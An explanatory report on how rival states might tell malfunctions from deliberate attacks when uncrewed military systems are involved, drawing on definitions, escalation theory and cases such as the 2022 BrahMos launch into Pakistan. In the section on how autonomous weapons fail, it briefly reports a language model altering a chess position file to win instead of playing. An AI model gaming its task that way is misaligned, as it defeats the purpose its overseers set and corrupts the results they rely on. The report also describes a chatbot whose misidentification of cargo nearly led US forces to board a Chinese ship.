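# Telling malfunction from attack: how rival states could interpret incidents involving autonomous military systems

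## What is the problem that a shared framework would solve?

Armed forces increasingly use uncrewed vehicles in places where they meet the forces of rival states, such as contested straits, disputed borders and the air just off another country's coast. When such a vehicle rams a ship, strays over a frontier or opens fire, the affected state has to judge whether somebody ordered the act or something went wrong. A shared interpretive framework is a set of definitions, rules of behaviour and procedures that rivals agree on in advance, so that both judge an incident by the same standard. The need for a framework grows as more of these vehicles are used. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two months later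 its organisers set near-term deadlines for building it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

In a hypothetical incident, the navies of two rival states, A and B, have shadowed each other for weeks in a strait that both states claim. At night, one of A's uncrewed patrol boats comes within 300 metres of one of B's frigates and fires a machine-gun burst that kills two of the frigate's sailors. The frigate can destroy the boat in seconds, and probably will. A's headquarters does not answer the radio, and B's fleet commander and ministers face the harder decision of whether to attack A's missile ships, which are forty kilometres away. If the burst was the start of an attack, B has a few minutes to hit those ships before they fire.

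### Four causes and two errors

The burst could have four explanations. Someone in A's chain of command may have ordered it, as an attack or a warning. A local commander may have fired without approval, an unauthorised action that the state did not intend. The boat may have malfunctioned, meaning that it behaved in a way its operators did not intend and nobody ordered. For example, its software might have classified the frigate's signal lamp as gunfire. The last possibility is an induced failure, in which an outsider caused the malfunction by jamming the boat's communications, feeding it false position signals (spoofing) or breaking into its software.

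*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, separates failures caused by malicious interference from those caused by weaknesses in the technology itself. One such weakness is brittleness, the tendency of machine-learning systems to fail in conditions unlike the ones they were trained for. The difference has political consequences. If B's own frigate was jamming the boat at the time, B helped cause the shots it now wants to respond to. If a third state was jamming it, both A and B have been attacked without knowing it.

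A boat with instructions to return fire may follow them exactly and still do something no commander would have wanted. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes such behaviour as "not a malfunction", since the program ran as written. It still belongs with malfunctions if the test is what the operators intended, and that test matters because B most needs to know whether anyone on A's side chose to shoot at the frigate.

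All these histories look the same from the frigate's bridge. The CNAS paper asks whether a state should read fire from an autonomous system as a signal from the other side's political leaders or as an accident. It concedes that the problem is not new, because governments have never been sure that a rival's captain is doing what his capital wants. With a crewed ship, though, B can at least assume that a person decided to fire, which it cannot assume with an autonomous boat. In the first minutes, A may know no more than B. Militaries value autonomy partly because it lets a vehicle keep operating after it loses its link to a controller, but a boat without a link cannot report what happened or receive an order to return.

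B can misattribute the burst in two ways. If it mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate act, it retaliates for an attack that nobody ordered and perhaps starts a war. If it mistakes a deliberate act for a malfunction, it loses ships it could have saved, and A learns that it can shoot at B's sailors and blame the software.

A rough calculation shows how the two costs pull against each other. Let p be the probability, in B's estimate, that A's leaders ordered the burst as the start of an attack. Let F be the cost of retaliating when they did not, and M the cost of holding back when they did. Retaliation has the lower expected cost when

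p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If missing an attack and retaliating over an accident would be equally bad, B should retaliate only when it thinks an attack more likely than not. If missing an attack would be nine times as bad, B should retaliate once it puts the chance of an attack at just over one in ten. Governments do not make this calculation explicitly, and they have intermediate options, such as moving their ships out of range. But the calculation shows why a government might shoot even when it thinks an accident quite likely.

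CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) gives reasons to expect M to be large between the United States and China. In missile-age naval warfare, the side that first attacks effectively tends to win, and a smaller navy that fires a surprise salvo may become the larger one within minutes. Chinese doctrine stresses sudden attack to seize control of the air and of information, and both sides would probably try to paralyse the other's command system. Each of these makes waiting riskier, and so lowers the level of suspicion at which a government would strike. According to the same study, few major wars have begun with a chance encounter between ships or aircraft, but the danger is higher in this case, partly because the two governments would disagree about whose waters the incident occurred in, and partly because they had made little use of the military communication links that Washington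 and Moscow relied on during the Cold War.

A shared framework could change p in B's calculation by providing evidence about what happened aboard the boat. It could also reduce M through an agreed routine for the first hour, in which A's missile ships turn away while the two headquarters talk.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

How much any human had to do with the burst depends on how A controls the boat. A remotely controlled system carries out commands that a person sends over a link, as when an operator ashore watches the camera feed and presses the trigger. An automated system responds in a fixed way to a condition its designers specified, as a simple naval mine does when a hull touches it. An autonomous system uses sensor data to work out its own steps towards a goal, so its designers cannot list in advance everything it will do. The difference between automated and autonomous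 is one of degree, and engineers draw the line in different places.

The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the human's role, not on how sophisticated the software is. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The full wording, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. So the boat could be an autonomous weapon even if an officer of A was watching it on a screen, ready to stop it. Fairly simple machines can also qualify. According to the CNAS study of 2024, the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects suitable electronic emissions and then attacks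 their source, probably already meets some parties' definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

These terms are not settled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning and that people routinely confuse the categories around it. The US wording may also change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the new version should cover the software that assigns targets to many vehicles at once. On that view, an investigator of the strait incident who examined only the boat might miss the system that chose the target, which could have been on a server ashore.

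Most uncrewed systems today still need a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end, though Russia has come closest. Jamming gives every military a reason to move away from that dependence. The same boat can also run under remote control until the link fails and under its own software afterwards. An outsider cannot readily tell which mode it was in. The 2024 CNAS study lists this among the things that states are unlikely to be able to verify, because the difference lies mostly in software. B therefore cannot assume that the boat was remotely controlled and conclude that a person must have fired.

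### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 report by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because a threshold can depend on one side's judgement alone, the other side may not know where it lies.

If the burst was a malfunction and B answers by sinking A's nearest missile ship, the escalation is accidental, because nobody ordered the event that set it off. Suppose instead that an admiral of A ordered the burst as a warning, aimed to miss, because B's navy had ignored warning shots at its own drones the month before. B, however, treats live fire at a crewed ship as an act of war and sinks the missile ship. This is inadvertent escalation, because the admiral acted deliberately but did not expect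 to cross B's threshold. CNAS illustrates accidental escalation with the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, in which bad weather and false radar returns led Americans to perceive a torpedo-boat attack that apparently never took place. Its example of inadvertent escalation is the German march through Belgium in 1914, which Berlin did not expect to bring Britain into the war.

The two need different remedies. For inadvertent escalation RAND recommends clarifying thresholds, so that A's admiral knows what B will not tolerate. Clearer thresholds do nothing to stop a faulty boat. There the remedy lies in how A manages its own forces and, once the boat has fired, in whether B can recognise the fault for what it is. The two can also follow one another. B sinks the missile ship in what it regards as a measured reply to the burst, while A, certain that it ordered no attack, sees an unprovoked sinking.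 A war that began by accident then grows through inadvertent steps. (Many writers use "inadvertent war" for all of this, which is worth remembering when reading them.)

### What rivals could agree on beforehand

Such a framework would be a collection of confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that make a state's military conduct easier for others to predict and interpret. The standard definition in UN disarmament work calls them "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation" and lists mutual trust as the last aim. The idea grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a set of rules for encounters between their navies, in 1972. Thirty-five states brought the term into diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Unlike arms control, these measures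 do not require any state to give up weapons.

The framework would first need common definitions. If state A truthfully reports a "malfunction" in its targeting software, but state B uses that word only for mechanical faults, B will think A is lying. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* describes a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2013, the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe could not agree on terms, so they decided to exchange lists of their national terms and work towards a joint glossary.

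With agreed thresholds, each side would know which incidents the other considers grounds for a forceful response and which it would handle with a protest or a demand for compensation. As a milder step, UN experts on cybersecurity have recommended that governments share how they classify incidents by scale and seriousness. But a state has a reason to keep its thresholds vague, since a rival that knows exactly where they are can operate just short of them.

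Rules of behaviour would help each state notice when the other's systems departed from them. If A's boats had always kept two kilometres from B's warships, the frigate's crew would have known that something was wrong well before the shooting, though not whether the cause was a fault or an order. Existing rules don't fully cover uncrewed systems. A Russian fighter once dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. These manoeuvres would have broken the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*.

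A needs a way to tell B within minutes that it has lost control of a boat, over a channel that somebody on B's side will answer. CNAS recommends mechanisms for this. But A would send the same message after a deliberate attack that it wanted to disown, so B also needs a way to check it. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, argue that confidence in military AI depends on governments agreeing when a system is behaving appropriately. Outsiders cannot see a boat's code, but they can see its course, speed, lights and broadcasts, and the 2021 CNAS paper cites this as an advantage of rules about conduct over limits on software. Without agreed rules, the frigate's recordings would show where the boat went but not whether it should have been there.

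No such framework was in force between rival powers in the spring of 2026. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, then still described an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, as something states could create. He lists two steps that governments have taken, a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, endorsed by sixty countries, and the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Neither would help B's fleet commander decide what the burst meant. The US–China channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 would at best supply the notification. The two countries also have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but CNAS concluded in 2024 that covering uncrewed surface ships, like the boat in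 the strait, would require amending these agreements or adding new ones.

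## How have states decided whether past incidents were accidents or attacks?

Several times since 2022, governments have had to decide whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Most of the cases involved missiles or simple drones, and no weapon chose its own target in any of them. They still show how little a government knows in the first minutes and how unreliable the first public explanation can be.

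### The BrahMos missile in Pakistan, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged civilian property and hurt nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and open sources. Pakistani radar picked up a fast object at 18:43:43 local time, 104 kilometres inside India. The object flew south-west for 70 or 80 kilometres, turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and hit the ground at 18:50:29. Pakistan had less than seven minutes between first detection and impact. (Nuclear-armed neighbours had been through something similar before: in September 1986 a Soviet missile went far off course and landed in China.)

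Pakistan's air force tracked the missile on radar but may have misjudged both where it came from and where it was going. The next day, Pakistani officials said they had first detected a supersonic missile of unknown type near the Indian town of Sirsa, and that it had probably been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned. Indian officials later said it was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base near there and none near Sirsa. Unnamed Indian sources also denied that the missile had been heading for the range. They said it had followed the route it would take in a war, and that "certain factors" had kept any real target out of danger.

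Pakistan nevertheless did not retaliate. *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (Bloomberg News, 2022) reports that Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile at India but stopped because an initial assessment indicated something was amiss. The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither government commented on it. On the record, Pakistani officials said only that they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime procedures differ from their wartime ones. Pakistan also suspended all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly placed its forward bases and strike aircraft on high alert.

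India said nothing for two days after the launch. It left the military hotline unused, while its air force shut down missile systems to prevent another launch. Pakistan went public on 10 March. The Indian defence ministry made its first statement on 11 March, blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). By then Pakistan had already forgone an immediate counter-strike, so the explanation cannot have been the reason for its restraint. Pakistani bases reportedly stayed on alert even after the statement, until 13:00 on 14 March.

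There were reasons to doubt that admission. Indian defence sources said that anyone launching a BrahMos has to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes, which makes an accidental launch seem unlikely. Indian officials later changed their account and began to blame human error. In August the air force dismissed three officers, saying that their departure from standard procedure was primarily responsible, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The Federation of American Scientists had already pointed out that India had a financial reason to prefer this version. In January, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest defence export contract, and a technical fault could have put off other buyers.

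Details of the mechanism came out when one of the three officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In its reply, which The Economic Times reported, the air force said that a launcher had set out in a road convoy, as part of an inspection, while the "combat connectors" of its missiles were still attached to a junction box. With the connectors attached, the launcher's commander could fire a live missile from inside the vehicle, and did. (The vehicle's official name is Mobile Autonomous Launcher, but a human crew operates it.)

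Sharma disputes the blame, claiming that two other officers overrode pop-up warnings and a conspicuous red alert about firing a live weapon. The air force calls his allegations against the more senior officer baseless. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) describes a later filing in which he says that the procedures did not make clear who should disconnect the missiles after a health check, and that nobody told him when his superiors altered the mission.

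By the air force's account, no component failed, so the word "technical" in India's first statement was wrong. The launch still counts as a malfunction because nobody meant to fire a live missile. Pakistan did not accept the corrected version either. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India was using individual error to cover up systemic faults in how it handles strategic weapons. The ministry repeated an earlier demand for a joint investigation, to which it said India had never responded.

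*The Indian Missile Launch in Pakistan*, published by CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, suggests that Indian air force personnel might have been trying to lure Pakistan into mobilising, or testing whether the missile could evade its air defences. It cites India's failure to use the hotline as part of its evidence of a bad motive. A simpler explanation is that people who have just fired a missile by mistake are slow to admit it. India's government also told an Indian court that it "stood embarrassed" and that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). It would be odd for a government to volunteer this if the launch had been a successful probe. But if India had called within the hour, Pakistani sceptics would have had much less evidence of bad intent.

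Luck and timing did much to contain the incident. The missile killed nobody and hit nothing of military value, and relations between the two countries were fairly calm that month. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the same launch during the 2019 Balakot crisis, when India bombed Pakistani territory, could have pushed the two countries into a very dangerous phase.

### The missile fired near a British aircraft, September 2022

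On 20 October 2022, Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told the House of Commons about an encounter three weeks earlier (*2022 Statement on the Situation in Ukraine*). Two armed Russian Su-27 fighters had spent about ninety minutes around an unarmed RAF RC-135 surveillance aircraft in international airspace over the Black Sea, and one of them had released a missile. The British aircraft completed its patrol and flew home. Wallace wrote to the Russian defence minister and suspended the patrols until he had an answer. Russia replied on 10 October that it had investigated and found a technical malfunction of the fighter, and it acknowledged that the incident had happened in international airspace. Britain then resumed the patrols with fighter escorts.

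Wallace endorsed the Russian explanation, telling MPs that "our analysis concurs that it was due to a malfunction", according to RNZ's *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023), which republished a BBC investigation.

In April 2023 leaked American documents gave a different account, describing the incident as a near shoot-down. Two US defence officials told the New York Times that the pilot had misunderstood a radar operator on the ground and thought he had permission to fire. He locked on to the British aircraft and fired, but the missile did not launch properly. Britain's defence ministry said much of the leaked material was untrue or manipulated. In September the BBC, citing three Western defence sources, gave a fuller account, in which the ground controller said something like "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission and fired.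 His wingman, who had not understood it that way, swore at him over the radio, but the pilot then released a second missile. In this version the first missile launched successfully but failed to lock on to its target, and the second fell from the wing.

The two later accounts differ on what went wrong with the missile, but in both, a pilot tried to shoot the aircraft down because he misread an order. The case is therefore an unauthorised action, although the pilot believed he had approval. The word "malfunction" could describe the missile accurately and still mislead people about the incident, because a failed launch would explain why up to thirty British crew members survived but not why the pilot fired at them.

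It is harder to say what Britain knew when Wallace spoke. The RC-135 carries equipment for intercepting communications, and the BBC's sources say it intercepted these ones, so British officials may well have had grounds to doubt Russia's explanation before they endorsed it. The defence ministry has not released the intercepts. The BBC suggests this is because Britain did not want to reveal the extent of its eavesdropping and neither side wanted a confrontation between Russia and a NATO member. In its response to the new account, the ministry mentioned a wish to "avoid unnecessary escalation".

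Wallace had also told MPs that Britain did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation by Russia. The later accounts support that judgement, since a pilot's misreading of an order is not a decision by Moscow. Britain seems to have given the public the wrong cause but correctly judged whether Russia meant to escalate, which was the question its response depended on.

Britain's decision to use escorts did not depend much on the cause, because an escort offers some protection against a confused pilot as well as a hostile one. According to Bowen (2023), in *Russian harassment of NATO aircraft and escalation risk*, Britain also told Russia about the escorts so that they would not come as a surprise. Bowen adds that states may present deliberate moves as accidents to confuse the other side. He also notes that Russia may have wanted to limit such surveillance flights, and that Britain did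 halt them for a while. A government that accepts a claim of malfunction can still give the other side something it wanted.

### Przewodów and the drones over Poland

At about seven in the evening on 15 November 2022, explosions killed two civilians and wounded four in the Polish village of Przewodów, about four miles from the Ukrainian border. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the Commons the next day that Russia had been carrying out an extended bombardment of Ukraine at the time (*Missile strike in Poland*, 2022). The obvious suspicion was that a Russian missile had hit a NATO country.

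Within a day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary-general said that the missile that hit Poland was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Ukraine's president at first insisted that it was not Ukrainian. Leaders had to settle who had fired the missile before they could consider intent. Once Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably Ukrainian, they no longer had to ask whether Moscow had meant to hit Poland. They still held Russia responsible for the bombardment that Ukraine had been defending itself against.

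In September 2025, Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. There was no doubt that the drones were Russian, but President Trump said publicly that the incursion could have been a mistake. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

The number of drones that cross a border at once is evidence of why they crossed. If each of a hundred drones in a raid had a one-in-a-hundred chance of straying over a border because of its own fault, one would stray on average, and the chance of ten or more straying would be less than one in ten million. A government that counted ten could reasonably rule out unrelated faults, but it could not yet conclude that somebody had ordered the crossing, because the drones may not fail independently. Jamming can disrupt the navigation of many drones at once, and an error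 in shared software or a shared route file would affect every drone that carried it. A large number of intruders therefore narrows the explanations to an order or a common cause, such as an induced failure.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an error in their own intelligence. CNN first reported the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

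Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

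CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The command and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said that the report "almost started a war". *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, gives a milder account, in which a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, but the abandoned operation was only a misuse of resources. The milder account fits the known facts better, since the ship sailed on and nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

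The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. People who know how often chatbots make things up are somewhat suspicious of a claim in a chat window, but the same claim formatted as an intelligence report looks like a trained analyst's work, so readers have little reason to check it. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common standard for catching them.

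If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have been in a stranger position than the frigate's crew in the strait. It would have correctly concluded that American forces had seized its ship on deliberate orders, but it could not have known that those orders resulted from a chatbot's mistake. If the United States had explained this later, the explanation would have sounded like an excuse. Any escalation that followed would have been inadvertent, provided that Washington had not expected a forceful reply. A framework that covered only the behaviour of uncrewed vehicles would not have helped either government.

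Chinese commentators took the episode as an argument for cooperation. Shen Yi, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the priority should be mechanisms to stop technological failures from becoming security crises, and that these mechanisms need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. The United States could adopt Tian's recommendation without an agreement.

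### Which evidence counted

In the first minutes, what a government already believes about its rival can matter more than anything on its radar. Take p again, the probability that the rival's leaders ordered an attack. Probability theory has a rule for revising such an estimate when new evidence arrives:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of seeing this evidence in an attack ÷ chance of seeing it in an accident).

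Suppose, hypothetically, that in a calm month Pakistani commanders knew only that an Indian missile was crossing the border and put the odds that it was an attack at 1 to 4. If a single missile with no apparent target is ten times as likely in an accident as in an attack, this evidence would lower the odds to 1 to 40, or about 2 per cent. In a crisis, the commanders might start at 4 to 1, and the same radar track would lower the odds to 4 to 10, or about 29 per cent. If they would strike once the probability of an attack exceeded one in ten, as in the earlier example, they would hold back in the calm month and strike in the crisis.

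The amount of harm also affected how governments responded, sometimes regardless of intent. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, nobody took it for an accident. Bowen recounts that President Trump still called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes beforehand because he thought it disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A government's restraint is therefore weak evidence that it thought an incident was accidental.

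Governments gave little weight to the responsible state's explanation by itself. India's explanation came too late to affect Pakistan's first decisions, changed within weeks, and rested on an inquiry that no outsider could examine. Britain did accept Russia's explanation, but it had ways of checking it that Pakistan lacked, and reasons for accepting it that had nothing to do with whether it was true. Governments also chose which evidence to publish. Britain kept its intercepts secret, whereas the United States quickly released video from its MQ-9 drone after a Russian fighter struck it over the Black Sea in 2023. Statistics on military accidents compiled from official statements therefore depend partly on what governments choose to disclose.

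The cases probably make governments look better at telling accidents from attacks than they are. All of them ended without war, which is partly why it was possible to reconstruct them afterwards. If a government mistakes an accident for an attack and responds with force, the fighting may destroy the evidence, and the incident may never be recorded as an accident.

Much of what was later learned about the BrahMos and RC-135 incidents came from people. The Indian inquiry questioned sixteen witnesses, and the two Russian pilots argued on a radio channel that others could hear. If an autonomous boat fired on a frigate, the boat would have no crew to question, and there might be no such argument to intercept. The best evidence would be the boat's own data, and the state that sent the boat would control most of it.

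## What counts as a malfunction in an autonomous weapon?

Even if A handed over all of the boat's data, investigators from the two states could disagree about whether the boat had malfunctioned. Engineers, the US military and scholars of US–Chinese crises classify the causes of such events differently, and an event that counts as an accident under one scheme can count as somebody's decision under another.

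### Fault, error and failure

Specialists in dependable computing divide what most people call a malfunction into a fault, an error and a failure. Much of the field uses the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure occurs when a system's outward behaviour departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, such as a bug, a broken part or a bad design decision. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes how one leads to another. A fault produces an error when it is activated, the error propagates until the system fails, and the failure can cause a fault in a larger system.

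Suppose the boat in the strait fired because of a flaw in its training data. A's engineers trained its software to recognise gunfire using thousands of night-time images, none of which showed a signal lamp. That gap is the fault, and it has no effect for months because nobody flashes a lamp at the boat. Then the frigate's crew does, and the software labels the flashes as gunfire. The wrong label is an error, and at this point it exists only inside the boat. Based on that label, the program that assesses threats marks the frigate as hostile, and the program that controls the gun follows its instructions to return fire. The burst is the failure, and it is the first step in this sequence that the frigate's crew can see.

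Safeguards could stop this chain of events at several points. A microphone that picked up no shots could override the camera, or an officer watching a screen could cancel the engagement. Even with such safeguards, a fault too rare to matter much on one boat can matter across a fleet. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody flashes a lamp at a boat on one night in fifty, that the software misreads one lamp in a hundred, and that the microphone and the officer together miss one such error in twenty. The result would be one mistaken burst of fire per 100,000 nights of patrol. If A has 200 boats at sea for 300 nights a year, it should expect 0.6 mistaken bursts a year, and the chance of at least one is 45 per cent. A trial lasting 10,000 patrol nights would probably miss the problem, because it would have a 90 per cent chance of ending without a mistaken burst.

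Nobody outside the armed forces has real figures of this kind, and the armed forces may not have them either. Sisson writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any type of AI-related military crisis.

An investigator can also trace the fault further back. The lamp images may be missing because an engineer overlooked them, because a manager refused to pay for more data, or because a foreign intelligence service deleted them. The boat would behave the same way in each case. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, counts careless handling of data as a weakness of the technology rather than as interference. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out who handled the data, possibly years before the incident.

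### The Pentagon's definitions

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, defines a failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". "Malfunctions" are one of many possible causes the Department of Defense lists. Others include human error, coding errors, poor communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as well as enemy cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

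The definition is broad because the directive is meant to make weapons safe, and a designer has to guard against jamming as well as bugs. The definition is less useful for explaining an incident to a rival. If an American officer told a Chinese counterpart that a boat had suffered a "failure", that could also mean that somebody else had attacked the boat or that its operators had made a mistake. India's BrahMos launch was also a failure under this definition, although no part of the missile or its launcher broke, according to the Indian air force.

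The directive uses a separate term, "unintended engagement", for the outcome it is meant to prevent. It means using force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. A boat that stalls has therefore failed without any unintended engagement. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, covered only force "resulting in damage", so a burst that missed the frigate would count under the 2023 text but not under the earlier one.

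The 2012 version also referred only to the intentions of "human operators". An operator who fires without approval intends to hit the target, so the shot would not have been an unintended engagement under that version. The 2023 text adds commanders, but it does not make clear whether an engagement is unintended when the operator intended it and the commander did not, as in an unauthorised action.

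The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an unarmed uncrewed boat that rammed a frigate, even if the collision killed sailors.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the revision of the directive was due by early September 2026, but no new text seems to have become public that autumn. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 directive repeated the list of causes from the 2012 version. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon is now to review the directive every year. A framework that borrowed the American wording would therefore need to specify which version it meant, or the United States could change the terms on its own.

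### How autonomous weapons fail

The lamp example is a case of brittleness in unfamiliar conditions. Testing cannot remove this risk entirely because conditions change after the tests end. The directive therefore calls for monitoring, to show when a new environment requires further tests. Without monitoring, a military will learn about unfamiliar conditions from incidents. This monitoring may not always happen in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects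 out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

Spoofing can produce a failure in which every component works. If somebody feeds the boat false satellite positions, it may go off course while its own log shows it exactly where it was meant to be. Investigators would find the discrepancy only by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the frigate's radar track. An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to notice the error by looking outside, and interference can mislead even crewed ships. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and maritime analysts blamed interference with its satellite navigation.

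Sometimes the fault is in the goal, because software can meet its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model told to win against a strong chess program sometimes altered the file recording the position of the pieces instead of playing better chess. This laboratory test of a language model provides little evidence of how often weapons would do anything similar, but the same kind of mistake is easy to imagine at sea. If A's engineers reward the boat's software for staying close to the frigate and forget to penalise it for blocking the frigate's path, it may learn to cut across the bows. That would look to the frigate's captain like an attempt to force a collision.

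A boat that loses communications needs a fallback, and any fallback can look hostile depending on where the boat is. A boat that stops may block a shipping lane, and one that heads home may pass through the other side's formation. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander set must break it off or request further input from its operator. Without a link, the weapon can only break off, and only if its software detects that it has exceeded those limits.

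Communications can also fail between parts of the same system. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it. Reuters attributed the Navy's recent setbacks with such boats to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. An officer ashore could have a perfect connection to such a boat and still be unable to control it.

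The hardest mechanism to test for is two systems reacting to each other. The best-known example is commercial and involves two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon in 2011. One program kept its price for a textbook about flies just below the other seller's, while the other kept its price about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million.

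The same arithmetic applies to vessels. Suppose A's boat answers any move by B's boat with one *a* times as forceful, measured by speed of approach, and B's boat answers with one *b* times as forceful. Each exchange then multiplies the force of the moves by *a* × *b*. The encounter dies down if this product is below 1 and escalates if it is above 1. With *a* at 1.2 and *b* at 0.9, the product is 1.08, so the moves double in force after about nine exchanges, which could take less than a minute. This happens even though B's engineers designed their boat to always respond with less force than it received.

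The fault lies in the combination of the two boats. Neither side could have found it by testing its own boat, because A does not know *b* and B does not know *a*. After a collision, each side's engineers could examine their boat, truthfully report that it worked as designed, and conclude that the other side had attacked.

### Sorting the causes of a crisis

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes technical failures from the ways governments use AI-enabled systems. She wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* with other members of an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University. She uses "disruption" to mean interfering with how something works, for example by corrupting or flooding its data, and "destruction" to mean disabling it by cyber-attack or physical force. The examples below apply her categories to the strait.

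| Cause of a crisis, after Sisson | Example in the strait |
| --- | --- |
| Technical failure: identifiable error in the AI model | Engineers find that the training images contained no signal lamps |
| Technical failure: unidentifiable error in the AI model | Nobody can explain why the software classified the frigate as hostile |
| Technical failure: unintentional signal distortion | A solar storm corrupts the boat's satellite position |
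| Government use: intentional disruption | B orders an AI-controlled jammer to cut the boat's link |
| Government use: intentional destruction | A's leaders order the boat to fire |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorised disruption | B's jammer, set to block small drones, also blocks the boat |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorised destruction | A local commander orders the boat to fire without approval |

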